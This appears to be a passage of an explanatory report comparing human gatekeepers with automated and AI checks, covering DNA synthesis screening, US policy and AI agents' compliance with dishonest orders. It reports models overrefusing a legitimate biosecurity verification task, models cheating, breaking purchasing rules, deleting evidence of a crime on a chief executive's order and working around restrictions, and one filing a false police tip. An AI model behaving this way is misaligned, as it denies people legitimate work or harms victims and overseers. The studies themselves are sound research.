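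Writing to the biosafety officer serves the same purpose as the pharmacist's call to a prescriber, and it can be just as slow. Carter and colleagues report that providers sometimes struggle to reach the right official while an impatient customer waits. Many customers say only that their order is for "research purposes", and some providers worry that asking customers to show they are legitimate will offend them.

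Even a full answer can be hard to judge. Carter and colleagues describe a workshop where a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess orders containing sequences from several organisms and came away with new respect for the people who do this for a living. A reviewer may see sequences from many pathogens in a week, and an expert on one may know little about the risks or ordinary uses of another.

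The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, has used standard forms and step-by-step guidance to try to make these judgements more consistent. In an early draft of one form, IBBIS asked every established institution for a sign-off from its safety officials. Reviewers of the draft pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, so IBBIS added other ways for a customer to show a legitimate need. A program that strictly enforced the first draft would have turned those laboratories away.

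### A job that people and software have always shared

Software has helped screen DNA orders almost from the beginning, whereas tellers and pharmacists did their work for generations before any machine took part. After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, one of the first companies to check its orders, agreed to try a program called Blackwatch. The program compared each order with the genetic sequences of pathogens and toxins that the American government controls. When it found a significant match, a person had to follow up.

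By July 2009, a group founded by five German companies had drafted a code of conduct under which software would search DNA orders for matches and human experts would work out which known sequence was closest. The experts were expensive, and the price of synthetic DNA was falling. That month, GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed dropping the human analysis and automatically comparing orders with a regularly updated list.

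Their approach was faster and cheaper but less comprehensive. Critics argued that it would work less well than the methods many firms already used, and according to Epstein and colleagues, its proponents had withdrawn it by September. That November, the two companies helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared protocol for screening both sequences and customers. The industry had openly debated whether to remove a human check, which is rare.

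The cost of human review has remained a problem. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that for gene-length orders, checking the customer costs a provider £0.95 an order on average and checking the sequence costs £0.10. For orders that the software flags, the customer check costs £73 and the sequence check £0.53. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that when the American government consulted on its guidance, many respondents named the manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening, because it takes expert staff.

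A careful provider therefore pays to investigate, delays honest customers' orders and may lose sales to a competitor that asks fewer questions. If a provider ships to the wrong person, the public bears most of the harm. This is a strong example of what Kraakman called inadequate private incentives. In most countries the main legal pressure comes from export controls, which penalise a provider for sending dangerous sequences abroad without a licence.

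Nobody knows exactly how many providers do these checks. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. The true share may be higher, since a firm can screen its orders without saying so publicly. Tests over the past two decades have documented some failures among providers that do screen.

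### How well the software raises a flag

Since August 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, has supplied a monthly test of sequence screening. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, providers get a set of 1,000 sequences from one of three partner organisations and label each one "flag" or "no flag". The score depends on 400 of them, half of which should be flagged.

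The test measures sensitivity, the share of the 200 concerning sequences that a provider flags, and accuracy, the share of all 400 sequences that it labels correctly. As of July 2026, the median sensitivity was 0.9675 and the median accuracy was 0.9788, so a typical provider missed six or seven of the concerning sequences and mislabelled eight or nine of the 400.

To meet NIST's thresholds, a provider needs a sensitivity above 0.95 and an accuracy above 0.75. A provider that caught every concerning sequence could wrongly flag up to 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. These thresholds make sense if a person will review each flag and clear the false alarms, but they would be a poor standard for a system that automatically refused every flagged order, especially since nearly all real orders are harmless.

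The median scores are well above both thresholds, but they don't show how far the lowest scores fell below them. Providers also know they are being tested, so the results show what their screening can do, and they might screen less carefully on an ordinary day. Above all, the test covers only the first stage. A provider could flag every concerning sequence and still ship one to the wrong customer after a careless review, so a sensitivity of 0.9675 doesn't mean that providers stop 96.75 per cent of concerning orders.

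The partner organisations remove the providers' names before passing the results to NIST. Readers therefore can't compare providers, which would normally be a drawback, but a public ranking could also help someone planning misuse to find a provider with weak screening. One of the 2030 goals in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from the funder Sentinel Bio, is to keep that information uncertain. The goals also include more than 80 per cent of companies screening both orders and customers, 90 per cent of providers correctly identifying sequences of concern in realistic tests, and legitimate customers still being able to get genetic material cheaply and with little friction.

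### Twelve real orders

NIST has also been through this process as a customer. It regularly buys pieces of viral DNA to make reference materials, which laboratories use to check that their diagnostic tests work. When it placed one such order in June 2025, the provider flagged the order and carried out customer screening on NIST before proceeding. NIST then sent the same order to other providers. Of twelve orders, providers followed up in some way on nine and filled three without any follow-up.

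The 25 per cent of orders that met no follow-up were not necessarily screening failures. NIST gives three possible explanations: the provider may not have screened for sequences of concern at all, it may have screened the order and judged the sequence safe, or it may have found a sequence of concern and recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Only the first is plainly a missing check. The second could be a sound judgement or a mistaken one, and the third is what a good reviewer should do when a national laboratory orders material for its normal work.

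NIST was entitled to the DNA, so shipping it was the right outcome in every case, and refusing outright would have been a mistake even if it looked strict. The exercise shows how often staff ask questions and how much trouble an honest buyer has, but it can't show how often staff would stop a dishonest one.

The twelve orders didn't go to twelve separate companies, because NIST ordered the DNA in two physical forms and asked some providers for both. With so few orders, one more or one fewer follow-up would change the share of orders that got a follow-up by about eight percentage points.

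The providers' records could settle what happened to the three orders if they include the reason each one went ahead. A note such as "flagged, known customer, approved" would show that a reviewer saw the order and decided to approve it. Without a note, an unquestioned order could mean either that a reviewer trusted the customer or that nobody looked.

### AI models as research assistants

Reviewers spend much of their time looking things up, such as whether a customer still works where she says she does and whether she has published relevant research. Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI could do this work. They gave five large language models profiles of 41 customers, based on real scientists in the life sciences from around the world, each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. The models could search the web, and the researchers ran each one with and without extra tools for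 searching scientific publications and sanctions lists.

Two of the paper's coauthors divided the profiles between them and did the same work by hand. One had spent more than a year developing tools and standards for checking customers, and the other builds compliance software that DNA providers use. The best AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the extra tools, passed 89.8 per cent of the researchers' tests, compared with 79.7 per cent for the two people. All ten combinations of model and tools did better overall than the people, and the lowest passed 83.7 per cent.

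Those overall rates combine tests of whether the screener reached the right conclusion about a customer with tests of whether it cited reliable sources, reported them faithfully and found relevant research. On the conclusions alone, the best model scored 90.2 per cent and the people 89.0 per cent, a difference of about two judgements in 164. The model's ten-point overall lead therefore came almost entirely from better documentation. Good sources make a conclusion easier for a reviewer to check, but they don't mean that the model was better at spotting a problem.

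With only 41 profiles, the study could not reliably detect a difference in correct conclusions smaller than 10 to 14 percentage points, so the model could be somewhat better or worse than the people. The comparison also favoured the models in some ways. The researchers spent much more effort refining the models' instructions than training the two people, who worked from an earlier version of the instructions. The lead author decided which answers were correct and knew whether each had come from a person or a model.

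All five models came out before November 2025, and newer ones may do better. Acelas and colleagues left out several others, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because those models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds, even though its purpose is to prevent misuse. A model that tends to refuse requests mentioning dangerous biology evidently may not be able to tell which ones it should refuse.

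The customers were real scientists with a public record, and nobody in the main test was trying to deceive the provider. The test therefore measured how well the models and people verify facts about mostly genuine customers, and it can't show how often they would stop a deceptive one. Acelas and colleagues say their results don't indicate how the models would cope with deliberate deception. Experienced professional reviewers might also do better than either group in cases that need more judgement, and the study may have included too few of those cases.

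### One minute for the human decision

AI assistance reduced the cost of screening a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 and the time from 15.6 minutes to 2.5. These figures include a person's final decision to ship the order, reject it or ask for more information. They exclude the costs of contacting the customer afterwards and setting up the system.

Gathering the information accounts for 10 cents of the $1.18. The other $1.08 pays a person, at the study's assumed wage of $54 an hour, to spend a little over a minute reading the AI's report and making the decision. Acelas and colleagues want that person to keep the final decision because AI could introduce biases and because a mistake could enable misuse or hold up legitimate research. They also want people to handle communication with the customer, which the study didn't test AI on.

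This arrangement leaves the final decision to a person, but a reviewer who used to spend fifteen minutes investigating a customer would now spend one minute reading what a model had found, and could get through about fifty reports an hour. A well-organised report might lead to better decisions than a hurried search. But a reviewer who does the search may notice something odd that the report wouldn't cover, and one who reads many reassuring reports in a row may stop reading them closely. The study timed the final decisions but didn't score them, so it can't show which effect is larger.

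A provider could test this before adopting the system by having some reviewers work from AI reports and others research the same customers themselves, then comparing their final decisions. It would also have to decide how to use the time saved. If reviewers spend it on doubtful cases, phoning biosafety officers and asking customers more questions, the check could become stronger. If the provider employs fewer reviewers instead, those who remain may have little chance to find a reason to refuse an order.

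A provider that doesn't check customers at all because of the cost has no human check to lose, so even an imperfect AI-assisted check would be an improvement. The same software could reduce protection at a company where it replaces a careful human reviewer. A study that compares AI only with careful reviewers would miss the improvement at the first provider, and showing that AI makes screening affordable wouldn't establish whether protection is lost at the second.

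The new process may be harder for legitimate customers who have little public record. Both the models and the people relied on public information, so a student, a technician or the founder of a new company might take longer to verify than a well-known professor. Acelas and colleagues warn that researchers in poorer countries, who already have trouble getting biotechnology products, could suffer most. The study probably understates this problem, because everyone in it had enough of a public record for the researchers to find them.

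### The American policy of November 2026

Until recently, American policy relied largely on providers' own statements that they screened orders. Under a 2024 framework, organisations with federal research funding were to buy only from providers that met its standards, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement, a national policy called NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

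Under NSTM-6, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified companies, called Adherent Suppliers. These companies must send their orders through a screener that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. The health department will publish the list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

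NIST will set the standards and run adversarial tests of both screeners and suppliers. These tests will go further than its current monthly test, in which a provider labels sequences it knows are part of a test. If the new tests cover customer checks as well as sequences, they could produce the first good estimate of how often the whole process stops the orders it should stop. The eight years of records could also help if they show how reviewers settled each doubtful case.

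The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A laboratory that has one no longer has to order from a provider, so the provider's reviewer never sees the request. The 2024 framework dealt with the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 also requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions under conditions that NIST must verify.

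Refusing by default is a much stronger design than a banking app's warning screen. But some scientists will have a legitimate need for a sequence that the screener blocks, and they will want an answer before their experiment spoils. They have to be able to reach someone who knows enough to judge the request and has the authority to release the order. Otherwise the machine would refuse orders as the human reviewer did, but a good explanation could no longer change the decision.

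An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a reason to control purchasing centrally. The requirements are being phased in and take full effect in October 2027, which leaves less than a year to record how providers' reviewers perform under the old system.

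### Who the rules leave out

NSTM-6 binds only buyers who take federal money. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many providers may screen every customer the same way, but the policy only encourages this. NTI points out that a future administration could change the policy and that NIST will need funding to carry out its new duties.

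Only Congress could extend the requirement to the whole American market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do this, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would require every provider that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress. That Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

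Support for legally required screening is unusually broad. Life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), which calls for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Major American providers have also backed legislation. Companies seldom ask for rules that raise their costs, but those that already screen would gain if their competitors had to do the same. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) caution in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could also protect large companies from competition.

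Britain and the European Union have taken different approaches:

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSTM-6 (United States) | In force by stages until October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, through their suppliers | Loss of funding |
| S. 3741 (United States) | Before Congress | All providers selling to American customers | Audits and adversarial testing |
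| Screening guidance (United Kingdom) | Published October 2024 | Users and providers operating in the UK | None of its own, as it is voluntary |
| Biotech Act (European Union) | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU | Audits by member states and penalties of up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue |

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* builds on existing laws on dangerous pathogens. One law it mentions is the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which regulates laboratories that store and work with certain pathogens and toxins. A British provider doesn't break any rule by ignoring the guidance, but it may break one of these laws if it supplies the wrong material.

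The European proposal would put the duty on the provider regardless of the customer. It would also require providers to assess whether a prospective customer has a legitimate need, a check that Acelas and colleagues compare to banks' identity checks. They think their AI-assisted process would fit such a rule because a person still makes the decision. The text could change before adoption, so a provider that redesigned its reviewers' jobs around the current draft might have to redesign them again.

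One country's rules can affect synthetic DNA orders in other countries because providers sell all over the world. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the market, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule covering everyone who sells to those buyers could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. That assumes foreign providers would also apply the American standard to their other customers. They might, since running two review processes costs money, but they could also keep human reviewers only for the orders the law covers and leave the rest to software.

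## Employees and helpers who refuse to take part

The owner of a building firm wants a bank loan that his real sales don't justify, so he asks his bookkeeper to enter invoices for work the firm never did. She can refuse, resign or tell the bank. Although she doesn't serve customers, she is as much a gatekeeper as someone who reviews DNA orders.

If an employee refuses to falsify the books, the owner can ask someone else or do it himself. Each person he asks learns what he is planning, and anyone who refuses could later be a witness. Doing the work himself takes time, and he may not know how. He may also drop the idea before asking anyone, because he doesn't want a colleague to think less of him. Nobody records the schemes that end this way, just as nobody records the people who stay away from a teller's counter.

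The number of helpers a scheme needs matters as well as their honesty. If it needs five, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about 8 per cent of the time. Real helpers don't decide independently, since a dishonest owner picks people he expects to agree, and a new employee is more likely to go along if everyone else in the office already has. But a group can still stop many schemes even when most of its members would obey.

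### When an AI agent can do the work

A business owner who uses an AI agent to commit fraud may not need to persuade anyone to help. If the agent refuses, there is no witness to his request unless the company that runs the agent keeps a record and somebody reads it. A bank that deals with the owner can't inspect his agent, so it depends on the agent's developer or supplier to make sure the agent refuses.

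Honest companies can lose this check too. Managers sometimes steal from their employers, and an accounts clerk who asks why the finance director wants to pay an unknown supplier is protecting the company. If the company replaces the clerk with an AI agent that takes instructions from the director, the payment may go unquestioned. The company can at least assess this loss by testing the agent and comparing it with its clerks.

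### The die-roll experiments

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared how people and machines respond to dishonest instructions. They argue that people, unlike machines, face a moral burden when they carry out such instructions. The work consisted of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

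Most of the studies used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. In these studies, everyone saw the same ten rolls on a screen. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

The first two studies examined the people who give the orders. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it, with one of three ways of instructing the program. In the second, which had 801 participants, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results were nearly the same in both:

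| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

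Participants who cheated by writing rules had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a 6 after a roll of 1. Those who used the dial could ask for profit and let the program produce the false reports. An owner who has to brief a bookkeeper is more like the participants who wrote rules, and one who tells an AI agent to get the loan approved is more like those who used the dial.

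The figure for the dial reflects a somewhat strict standard of honesty. Only the setting at the accurate end of the seven counted as honest, so a participant who stopped one notch short counted as a partial cheat. But between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The pattern also held when the researchers relabelled the dial.

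### Who carried out the instructions

In later studies of the agents, the researchers asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for a machine. The writers themselves said that about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, and the language model GPT-4 acted as the machine. The human agents could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing could cost them money.

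When the instructions called for full cheating, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4 still complied far more often when the researchers secretly gave each kind of agent instructions meant for the other, so the difference didn't depend on people writing bolder instructions for machines.

They repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. When instructed to declare nothing, human agents complied 26 per cent of the time and GPT-4 complied 61 per cent.

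Given those instructions in the tax game, people were no more likely than GPT-4 to be fully honest, as both declared all the income in 35 per cent of cases. But people cheated partially more often, in 39 per cent of cases compared with 4 per cent for GPT-4. Partial cheating still cost the Red Cross money, though less than full cheating would have.

In the die-roll game, people didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked human agents to. In the tax game, they asked machines to cheat slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents. Köbis and colleagues therefore expect much of any increase in cheating to come from machines complying more often and from people delegating more tasks.

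In another study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A high average refusal rate across agents on the market may therefore give little protection if a dishonest principal can choose among them.

### What guardrails changed

The researchers then tested four models with guardrails, meaning added text that discourages or forbids bad behaviour. They tried three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each message in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. Without guardrails, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll game, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude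 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 per cent.

In the die-roll game, guardrails reduced compliance with requests to cheat overall, but much of the reduction came from GPT-4, the oldest model, which mostly stopped cheating under all six arrangements. The other three models still cheated more often than not under every arrangement except the ban at the end of the user's request. That ban also worked best in the tax game, where most of the other messages helped too.

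A company could automatically add such a ban to every request its staff make to an agent. But somebody has to foresee the particular kind of cheating, whereas a bookkeeper doesn't need a separate written ban for each kind of false invoice. If a dishonest owner set up his own agent, it would have no such ban unless its supplier added one. Köbis and colleagues don't find the result encouraging, because a general message in the standing instructions would be much easier to apply widely.

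### From 25 cents to a crime

Cheating in die-roll games predicts some dishonesty outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. These are mostly petty offences, and participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about their own ten rolls. A bookkeeper who risks prison has more reason to refuse than an online participant who gives up a small bonus. She also has more reason to agree if she depends on her salary and the owner is her boss. The 42 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many employees would help with a fraud.

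The gap in compliance between people and machines could also change with the stakes. Developers train models to refuse serious crimes, so a model that lies about dice might still refuse to invent invoices. The models complied less in the tax game, and Köbis and colleagues suggest this is because it invoked well-known norms. But the human agents also complied less in that game, so higher stakes don't necessarily close the gap. The games also didn't include colleagues, who can draw a hesitant employee into a fraud or give her the confidence to refuse.

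All four language models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. The experiments' design is still useful because it gave people and machines the same instructions and counted what each did. The newer tests described below don't compare AI agents with people.

### Newer tests of rule-following

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models the job of purchasing assistant at a simulated company. Each model worked in an office chat and was given instructions to keep costs down and information about a state environmental rule on purchases above $1,000. An employee then asked for printer toner. Two suppliers with the environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800. Three uncertified suppliers charged about $3,000 and delivered sooner.

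The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information about fines, and ran each combination 25 times. The least compliant model chose a certified supplier in 43.5 per cent of runs and the most compliant in 89.5 per cent. Some wordings didn't require anyone to use certified suppliers, and one explicitly made this optional, so those averages include purchases from uncertified suppliers that broke no rule. When the rule was a plain order with no mention of fines, ten of the twelve models followed it every time, and the lowest rate was 83 per cent.

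The researchers also added typical office pressures, and no model followed the rule under every condition. Neither a model's scores on standard safety tests nor its developer's description of its training predicted how well it would do. A company that wants an agent to follow its rules therefore has to test the agent on those rules, in conditions like those of the actual job. Ten of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the results may not apply to the most capable commercial models.

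The model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96 per cent of the 6,743 violations that the researchers classified. A clerk who gives in to her boss seldom writes down that she knew the rule, so an agent could leave an auditor better evidence. That evidence helps only if somebody reads it, and the purchase may have gone through by then. Two of the four most compliant models also had the highest shares of violations with no mention of the rule, so an auditor should check an agent's compliance and its explanations separately.

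In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models the job of monitoring staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, and told them to obey the chief executive and protect the firm's profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to see the chief executive, and then written from the basement, injured and asking for help. The chief executive told the model to delete that employee's messages.

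Each model faced the same scenario ten times. Four refused every time, seven deleted evidence every time and five did some of each. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. One invented scenario can't show how often agents would conceal real crimes, and some models may have recognised it as a test. But the crime was hard to miss, and many of the models that deleted the messages described the crime in their reasoning before doing so.

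### What a developer publishes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results on one set of 112 harmful tasks for a model that can operate a computer. The tasks cover surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71 per cent of them, or all but 16, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, refused 93.75 per cent.

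In a separate test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3 per cent of malicious requests and helped with 98.4 per cent of legitimate ones, some of which looked suspicious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often but refused malicious requests least often.

Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so customers may see more refusals. The requests were also closer to online abuse than to the false invoices or odd payments that an office clerk might question. The figures also go out of date quickly, as the successors to the 5.1 models came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

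Refusing a harmful request is also different from accepting a limit during an ordinary task. In most of the cases of unintended model behaviour that Anthropic reported in October 2026, its models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

### Obedient people and consistent machines

An employer could reasonably object that the human check was never very good. Even in a game with pennies at stake and no boss present, 42 per cent of people cheated fully when asked, and in the tax game about two-thirds cheated at least in part. The employees and notaries in the robo-signing affair also complied. Some employees do more than obey, and join a fraud for a share of the money.

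A well-trained model might refuse wrongful requests more reliably than a person. It has no salary to lose, owes the owner no favours and doesn't get used to small lies over several years. A developer can also improve a model's refusals for every customer at once, whereas a company has to train its clerks one at a time and start again when they leave. A model that handles millions of requests and consistently refuses the wrongful ones could prevent more harm than a workforce in which only some people refuse.

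Rivasseau's results give this argument some support, since four models refused in all ten runs. But ten runs are too few to show that a model would refuse reliably across millions of requests. A model that obeyed one time in ten would have about a 35 per cent chance of refusing ten times in a row. The runs also used identical text, so they don't show whether the same model would refuse a different order of the same kind.

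Models can also be consistent in obeying, as seven were in all ten runs. A model that wrongly treats a certain kind of request as acceptable is likely to make the same mistake for every customer who makes that request. Even a model that refuses 99.9 per cent of wrongful requests would let through 1,000 in every million. Those are more likely to cluster around the kinds of request that the model handles badly than to be scattered at random, so a scheme could rely on them.

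People have different blind spots, so in the scheme that needed five helpers, each with a 60 per cent chance of agreeing, at least one would usually have refused. If copies of one model did all five jobs and always gave the same answer, the chance that all five would agree would rise from 8 to 60 per cent. If the model refused, the scheme would fail. When a company replaces several clerks with one model, the average refusal rate matters less than whether an independent check remains to catch what the model misses.

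A developer who finds an error shared by every copy of a model can correct it in all of them, but someone has to find it first. When five clerks see the same false invoice, any of them might mention it to an auditor, but if a model accepts the invoice as genuine, none of its five copies will report it.

### Should an AI agent report wrongdoing?

A bookkeeper who refuses may also go to the police, and some of the models in Rivasseau's test tried to do something similar. In 16 of the 160 runs, including all ten with GPT-5.2, the model tried to get help for the injured employee or alert someone. In another 39 runs, the model refused to delete the messages but didn't try to raise the alarm, though most people would want it raised when a man is bleeding in a basement.

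In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing, under strict rules. Companies know much more about what their systems do than customers can find out. An agent inside such a system could notice, for example, that a website was collecting data from people who had refused consent. AI also processes more information than people can monitor, so some violations may go unnoticed unless an agent reports them.

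Slavkovik and colleagues also give reasons for caution. People let AI systems into their homes and private affairs, and a device that reports its owner may breach a confidence that the law should protect. In one example from earlier research, a smart house detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room and calls the police. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong privacy protection in the home. They also warn that outsiders could exploit a reporting channel to obtain confidential information, and that companies have little reason to pay for a system that might inform on them.

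Another risk is false accusations, which could be common because most principals are honest. Suppose a million small firms use the same bookkeeping agent and 1,000 of them are committing fraud. If the agent reported 80 per cent of the fraudulent firms and only 1 per cent of the honest ones, it would make 800 correct reports and 9,990 false ones. More than nine in ten of its reports would be false, and the police would have to investigate them all or start ignoring them.

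An AI model has already sent a false report to the police, though it wasn't trying to expose anyone. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and in July 2026 it submitted a form to a Philadelphia police site indicating that the sender might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the form as spam, so it never reached investigators, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune.

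A wrong refusal usually does less damage than a wrong report. An honest owner whose agent won't enter an invoice can explain, show the contract or enter it himself. If the agent calls the police instead, the owner may face an investigation before he knows why. An agent could therefore reasonably refuse on weaker evidence than it would need to report. As a middle course, it could escalate the task to someone other than the person who gave the order. In the case of the finance director and the unknown supplier, that might be the company's auditor.

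Slavkovik and colleagues propose a similar order for reports. An agent would normally report first to the organisation's own compliance staff. If they failed to act, the report could then go to an independent auditor or a regulator. In an urgent case, the agent could go straight to the auditor or regulator. Someone would screen each report for consistency and evidence, and abuse of the system would carry penalties. The law would also need work. A European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it also covers someone who sets up a machine to do the reporting. They also ask who is liable when the machine is wrong.

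Their scheme covers reports about the organisation that makes or deploys an agent. They treat a report about the agent's user as an exception to confidentiality that needs its own justification, not as whistleblowing. Under their rules, a company's purchasing agent could therefore report the company, but an agent keeping the books for the building firm's owner would have no ready-made channel for reporting him. He may also have no compliance department or superior that it could alert. The agent could still refuse to enter the invoices, and its supplier could have a person review his request.

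## Testing whether an automated check still refuses

A company that replaces its tellers, order reviewers or bookkeepers with software can test whether the software still refuses requests it should refuse by sending it some. The result depends on which cases the tester picks, how many there are and what counts as a refusal, so a careless test can make almost any system look good. A company should run such a test only on its own system or, with written permission, on a supplier's.

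### Building a fair comparison

Suppose a bank wants to compare a new payment system with its branch staff. It starts with past cases whose outcome it knows, such as withdrawals that customers later reported as fraud and withdrawals that paid for real purchases, such as a boat. It then adds honest requests that look fraudulent. For example, an 80-year-old widower might withdraw $12,000 in cash for the first time to pay builders, because his late wife always dealt with them.

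Before the test, someone who isn't taking part in it decides the right answer to each case, with as much time and information as they need. The bank also withholds some cases from the software's developer, who could otherwise tune the product to the test.

Staff and software then work through the same cases under the conditions of the real job. If tellers can question a customer, someone should play the customer in the test and give the same answers to any software that asks questions. The tester scores the final outcome, here whether the money leaves the account. An alert that nobody reads is a miss, and so is a payment that the software flags but a tired reviewer releases. The tester should count long delays to honest requests separately.

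Using the same cases also lets the tester see where staff and software disagree. These are invented results for 100 harmful requests:

| | Staff stopped it | Staff let it through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software stopped it | 80 | 8 |
| Software let it through | 6 | 6 |

The software stopped 88 requests and the staff stopped 86. This difference could easily be luck, because the two disagreed on only 14 cases, which split 8–6. Reading the six cases that only the staff stopped is more useful. If in most of them the teller noticed someone coaching the customer, the bank would lose that check by removing the teller.

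### Why most flags are false

Software often flags a request and leaves the decision to someone else. Three rates describe how well it flags requests. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and it depends heavily on how common harmful requests are.

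Suppose a DNA provider receives 100,000 orders a year, of which 10 are harmful. Its software flags 97 per cent of harmful orders and 2 per cent of legitimate ones. It will flag about 10 harmful orders and 2,000 legitimate ones, so about 0.5 per cent of its flags will be right.

The same software would look far better in a test where half the cases were harmful, as in the scored part of NIST's test for DNA providers. Given 200 harmful and 200 harmless orders, it would correctly flag 194 and wrongly flag 4, so 98 per cent of its flags would be right. Overall accuracy is as weak a guide here as the agreement rate in Nolla's pilot, because software that approved all 100,000 orders would be 99.99 per cent accurate.

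Whether the provider refuses the right orders therefore depends on the follow-up. If it automatically refused every flagged order, it would turn away 2,000 honest customers to stop 10 harmful orders. If reviewers investigate each flag and refuse nine in ten of the harmful orders they see, the stop rate is 0.97 × 0.9, or about 87 per cent. But they get about 200 false alarms for each real one and may start approving flagged orders out of habit. If they refuse only half of the harmful orders they see, the stop rate falls to about 49 per cent, although the software's sensitivity is still 97 per cent.

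Reducing the software's false positive rate could do more good than raising its sensitivity. If sensitivity rose from 97 to 99 per cent, the software would flag one more harmful order every five years. Halving the false positive rate would save the reviewers 1,000 investigations a year, giving them more time for the doubtful orders. Reviewers who see only flagged orders can't catch anything the software misses, so the provider should also send them a random sample of the unflagged orders.

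### Announced and unannounced tests

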